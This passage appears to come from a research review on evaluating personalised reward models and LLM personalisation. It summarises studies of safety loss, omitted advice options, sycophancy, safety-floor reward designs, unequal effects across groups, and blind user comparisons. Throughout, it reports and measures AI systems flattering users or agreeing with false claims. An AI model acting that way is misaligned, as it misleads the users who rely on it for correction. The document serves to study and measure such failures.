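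A reward model can also lose abilities while it learns a user's tastes. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning and fine-tuned a copy on each user's choices. The copies' scores fell by up to 20% on RewardBench, which tests, among other things, whether a model scores correct reasoning above faulty reasoning and refusals above dangerous answers.

The effect of personalisation on safety and reasoning depended on the dataset. On TL;DR, where users mostly agree, scores for both hardly changed. On P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM, the personalised copies became much better at predicting their users' preferences but much worse at safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues link this to how much room there is for personalisation, since a model has to change more to fit a user who differs more from the majority. The reassuring result, on TL;DR, is the only one from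 real people, as the other two datasets are simulated.

The content of the data may matter too. A reward model trained on the choices of a simulated P-SOUPS user who always prefers the concise answer, or the one a schoolchild could follow, could learn to reject a long and careful proof. The comparison also lacks a control, such as a shared model fine-tuned on everybody's choices. Any further training on narrow data can make a model forget earlier skills, so the shared model might have shown some of the same loss.

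A fall in RewardBench accuracy does not show that users will receive dangerous answers, because the policy may refuse a risky request even if the reward model scores a dangerous answer above a refusal. An evaluator has to generate responses to risky requests with both the shared and the personalised reward model and check whether those responses are safe.

### Irrelevant details and missing options

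Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, examined generated responses directly. They gave 13 language models a user profile, retrieved memories of earlier conversations, both or neither. They then looked for irrelevant personal details, useful options that the answer left out, and drift towards the user's opinions. These are averages over the 13 models, on scales where 100 is best:

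| Measure | No personal information | Profile and memories |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps irrelevant details out | 100 | 54 |
| Mentions options useful to this user | 81 | 40 |
| Resists drifting towards the user's view | 87 | 25 |

The first baseline is nearly automatic because a model without a profile has no personal details to insert. The third measure compares each response with a general one, so it may also penalise some legitimate adaptation. The second measure is the most informative. For each of 100 requests for advice, the researchers pooled the options that models suggested to 50 different personas, which gave about 20 options, and marked the ones that would be useful to each persona. Personalised answers should drop options that don't suit the user, but these answers also dropped more than half of the options that did.

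Most of the change came from profiles rather than memories, and some of it was easy to reverse. When Gemini 2.5 Pro first had to consider whether it needed the personal information, its score for keeping out irrelevant details rose from 22 to 81. Two other scores rose less, from 22 to 36 for useful options and from 0.4 to 21 for resisting the user's view.

These experiments put information in the prompt and do not use a personalised reward model. The failures they found are still worth looking for, because a reward model trained on a user's choices could learn to favour the same kinds of response.

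### When agreement becomes sycophancy

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with or flatter users when they need correction, so agreeing with a true statement doesn't count. It is a particular danger for personalisation because the easiest preference to learn about many people is that they like to be told they are right.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, wrote 3,298 messages that invite agreement, labelled each claim by whether it deserves agreement, and sent the messages to 14 language models. Adding a profile of the simulated user directly before the message raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Adding a different persona's profile had little effect, so the increase depended on the profile matching the user.

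The same paper examined human preference data, which bears more directly on reward models. People chose the more agreeable response slightly more often than the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, an older set of crowdworkers' choices, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in *Community Alignment*. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate, but for false moral claims it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in *Community Alignment*. So how much flattery a reward model learns depends heavily on whose choices it is trained on. These figures are averages over many people, and a personalised model could learn to reward agreement much more strongly from a user who prefers it.

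Written rubrics can also lead models to agree inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring rubrics for 20 admirable qualities, such as supportiveness, without mentioning agreement. The rubric for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. A small policy model trained on rubrics that emphasised these qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the rubrics emphasised the opposite qualities. The effect was modest even though the researchers had picked the qualities most likely to produce it. But personalised reward models such as P-GenRM, which writes a new rubric for every request, could also reward inappropriate agreement with individual users.

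The effect also depends on the model's role. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine language models and found that personalisation generally made them more emotionally validating. It also made them more likely to challenge the user's assumptions when giving advice, but more likely to give up their position under pressure when acting as a social peer. A sycophancy test should therefore cover both roles. *OP-Bench* (2026) adds a case specific to systems with memory, in which the user mentions an earlier conversation that never happened and the system responds as if it had.

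None of these experiments compares a personalised reward model with a shared one. An experiment that did would need to test both with the same policy and the same false claims, and count how often each reward model leads to a response that endorses the claim.

### Which preferences a system should decline to follow

Few people would object to a chatbot that learns to write shorter answers, but it is harder to say what it should do for a user who prefers to have a false belief confirmed or who likes advice that would hurt someone else.

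One argument for following such preferences is that adults are entitled to decide what they want from a conversation. Someone who has had a terrible day may want comfort and no analysis, and Wang and colleagues accept that adapting to a user's mood can be right in a companion app and wrong in a factual answer. Dong and colleagues also point out that a fairly small group of researchers and organisations now decides what AI systems should aim for, and that personalisation could spread that power more widely. A long list of forbidden preferences would return much of that power to whoever writes the list. The burden would probably fall on preference minorities, because their unusual wishes are the easiest to mistake for harmful ones.

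However, a quick choice between two responses is weak evidence of what a person would want on reflection. In *PRISM-X*, in which people rated conversations with several models, each extra point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale was associated with a rating about 2 points higher out of 100, after adjusting for length and other traits. The same people might not have asked for flattery if given the option. Preference pairs also leave out the views of third parties who would be hurt by bad advice.

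It also matters whether the user stated the preference or the system inferred it. Participants in *PRISM-X* gave an average acceptability score of 74 out of 100 to methods that learn from explicit judgements and stated wishes, and 53 to methods that infer preferences from information such as chat history or psychological traits. A user whose past clicks suggest a weakness for conspiracy theories has not decided to receive them, unlike a user who asks for blunt answers.

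One way to set limits is to split the reward into a personal part and a part that applies to everybody. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, study this for simulated robots and a small language task:

reward for user u = personal reward for u − K, if the behaviour is unsafe.

If a response's personal reward always lies between −M and M, the personal rewards of two responses can differ by at most 2M. Subtracting a penalty K greater than 2M from the reward of each unsafe response therefore guarantees that every safe response outranks every unsafe one, for every user. For example, if M is 3 and K is 5, an unsafe response that a user loves scores −2 and ranks above a safe one the user hates, which scores −3. If K is 7, the unsafe response scores −4 and ranks below the safe one. A developer can get the same result by removing unsafe responses before the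 personalised model ranks the rest.

A safety floor only works if somebody has defined what is unsafe. Lin and Brown show that if everyone shares the same safety criteria, a single reward model trained on enough of their choices will learn to rank safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour. But when the majority supplies most of the data, the model also learns the majority's tastes, as other shared reward models do. A safety floor learned from pooled preferences could therefore bring back the bias that personalisation was supposed to remove.

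The case for a limit that applies to all users is strongest for claims that can be checked and for serious harm to others. It is much weaker for contested moral and political questions, where "safe" can easily come to mean "what most annotators think". On those questions, a system can adapt its tone and examples to the user while still presenting the main opposing view.

### Whether the costs fall unequally

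An evaluator can measure these harms in the same way as gains in accuracy, user by user and then by group. In a test for sycophancy, every group should receive the same set of claims, some true and some false. Otherwise, if older users made more false claims than younger ones, they would get more unwarranted agreement even from a system that treated everyone alike. Including true claims helps detect a system that avoids sycophancy by contradicting everyone. Before adding any profile, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that unwarranted agreement averaged 34% with simulated users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% with those who welcomed it. The users who received fewer corrections were also those least likely to look for them elsewhere.

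Wang and colleagues report that the useful options missing from personalised advice varied with the persona's gender, age and physical health, in ways that reinforced stereotypes. Their measure takes the share of a group's members for whom an option is both useful and missing, then subtracts the same share for everyone else. This can show a gap even when the system makes the same proportion of mistakes for both groups. For example, if an option is useful to all 20 older users and to 4 of 20 younger ones, and the system omits it for half of the people in each group who could use it, the rates are 50% and 10%, a gap of 40 points. Dividing by the number of people in each group who could use the option removes this false gap. With about 2,000 options and ten attributes to compare, some differences will also arise by chance.

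The benefits can also differ between users. *UXBench Pro* (2026) uses an automated evaluator to compare responses written with and without a user profile. Personalised responses won 63% of comparisons for users who give expressive feedback, but only 40% for rural users and 37% for people who seldom use AI. Responses written without a profile won 62.5% of comparisons when the evaluator had no access to the profile and 54.8% when it did. An evaluator without information about the user will underrate personalisation, but the non-personalised responses won most comparisons in both conditions.

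### Asking users to judge

The most direct test is to show new users both systems' responses without saying which is which:

1. Recruit people whose data played no part in training, including enough members of the groups that matter, and collect the same number of adaptation pairs from each.
2. Have each person write new prompts. For each one, sample a set of responses from a single policy, then let the shared and the personalised reward model each pick one.
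3. Show the two picks in random order, without labels, and ask which is better. If both models picked the same response, record a tie.
4. On some prompts, run a swap test by replacing the personalised pick with one made using another participant's parameters.
5. Repeat some comparisons later to measure consistency, and have other people check all the responses for errors and unsafe advice, which the user may not notice.

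Because both picks come from the same set of responses, any difference between them is due to the reward models. Training two policies instead would be closer to some real products, but it would take more compute, and the training could also cause differences.

*PRISM-X* is the closest large experiment so far. It brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries, two years after they supplied their preferences. Each talked to four anonymous models: an ordinary Llama model, a version fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM choices, a version that also had a learned embedding for each user, and a model with a description of the user in its prompt.

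| Model | Chosen as best first response | Rating compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with user embeddings | 31.8% | +5.8 points |
| Fine-tuned on everyone's choices | 28.5% | +4.3 points |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – |
| User description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 points |

Three quarters of the improvement in ratings came from training on pooled choices. Personalising the model to the individual raised ratings by another 1.46 points out of 100, a small but statistically significant difference. When participants ranked the models after a full conversation, the rankings of the two fine-tuned versions did not differ significantly.

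Both fine-tuned models wrote longer answers than the other two and scored half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale. One of the fine-tuned models had no information about individuals, so this was a drawback of training on people's preferences in general.

The experiment does not answer the question for unseen users, because all 530 people had supplied training data. It also used the original P-RLHF, which has no separate reward model and gives new users only a generic embedding. Shenfeld and colleagues used a personalised reward model and reported that people preferred its responses to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time, but default answers are an easier baseline than a shared reward model trained on the same choices. No published study seems to have had unseen users compare personalised and shared reward models.

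Having substitutes judge responses is cheaper than asking the users themselves, but less informative. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026), three volunteers learned what a user was supposed to prefer and then compared two personalised systems without knowing which was which. The new method won 43 of 96 comparisons, lost 31 and tied 22, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even a clear win would only have shown that its responses better matched the preferences the volunteers had learned.

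Simulated judges predicted preferences less well for individuals than for the whole sample. *PRISM-X* had GPT-4o play each participant and rank the same conversations. Over the whole sample, its results correlated almost perfectly with the human ones, although it reversed the top two models, the pair that matters most here. GPT-4o picked the participant's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

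A real comparison would have to be fairly large. In *PRISM-X*, the personalised model won 53% of the first choices that went to either of the two fine-tuned models. Detecting a true win rate of 53% with 80% power in a one-sided 5% test takes about 1,700 independent comparisons. That means about 250 people if each makes ten comparisons and there is some similarity among one person's answers. Estimating the win rate separately for each group would require about 250 people per group.

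The test should also last longer than one session. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 992 people to a personalised or an ordinary chatbot and had them discuss relationships with it on five consecutive days. Their sense of the chatbot's competence, usefulness and closeness changed over the five days, mainly because of repeated use, and this happened with both chatbots. Without the ordinary chatbot as a control, researchers might have attributed these changes to personalisation. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared personal information, which a single blind choice between two responses could not have revealed.
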